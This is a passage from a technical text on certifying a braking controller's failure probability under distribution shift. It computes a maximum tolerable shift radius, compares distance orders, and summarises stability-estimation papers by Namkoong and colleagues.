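Engineers who cannot justify a value of ρ can instead report the largest value for which the certificate still holds. If ε̄ is the certified limit on V_R, the probability that a sampled situation lies within R of a failure, the ρ/R bound gives

ρ_max = R(ε − ε̄).

For the braking controller designed with half-metre neighbourhoods and 753 scenarios, ε̄ is about 3.1%, so ρ_max is 0.5 × 0.019 = 0.0095 metres, or about 1 centimetre. Neighbourhoods of 1 metre would double ρ_max but make the braking harsher.

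For a ball around the recorded sample, the exact condition gives the largest radius directly. In the earlier example with 100 samples, that radius was 0.015 metres. Sampling error alone can exceed this. Even in the one-parameter problem, a sample of 100 records typically lies 0.031 metres from P, which would leave no room for a shift.

The report must also state the order of the distance. Rearranging a result of Hakobyan and colleagues gives the largest radius for distances that average a higher power of the displacement. In the same example, where the five nearest samples are 0.1 to 0.5 metres from failure, the largest certified radius with squared displacements is √(0.05 × 0.11) = 0.074 metres. This is not a stronger guarantee than the 0.015 metres for unsquared displacements, because squaring gives large displacements more weight.

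Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, similarly define a system's stability as the smallest change in its environment that pushes performance past an acceptable limit. The user chooses only the limit, which is usually easier than guessing the size of a shift, and can compare designs by their stability. The paper also shows that estimating stability against a large loss of performance takes more data. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (2024) extends the idea to shifts that change both the situations themselves and how often they occur, with a separate penalty for each. An infinite penalty on changing the situations leaves only changes in frequency, such as a different share of icy roads.

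Relying on a single number can still be misleading. The simulator that rounds gaps to the nearest 10 centimetres shifts them by 2.5 centimetres on average, which exceeds the braking controller's ρ_max of 1 centimetre, even though the half-metre neighbourhoods cover this error completely. The engineers can avoid the problem by stating the distance and the share of episodes that may fall outside it separately. With confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶, the controller fails in at most 5% of road episodes if all but 1.9% of them can be paired with sampled situations at most half a metre away.
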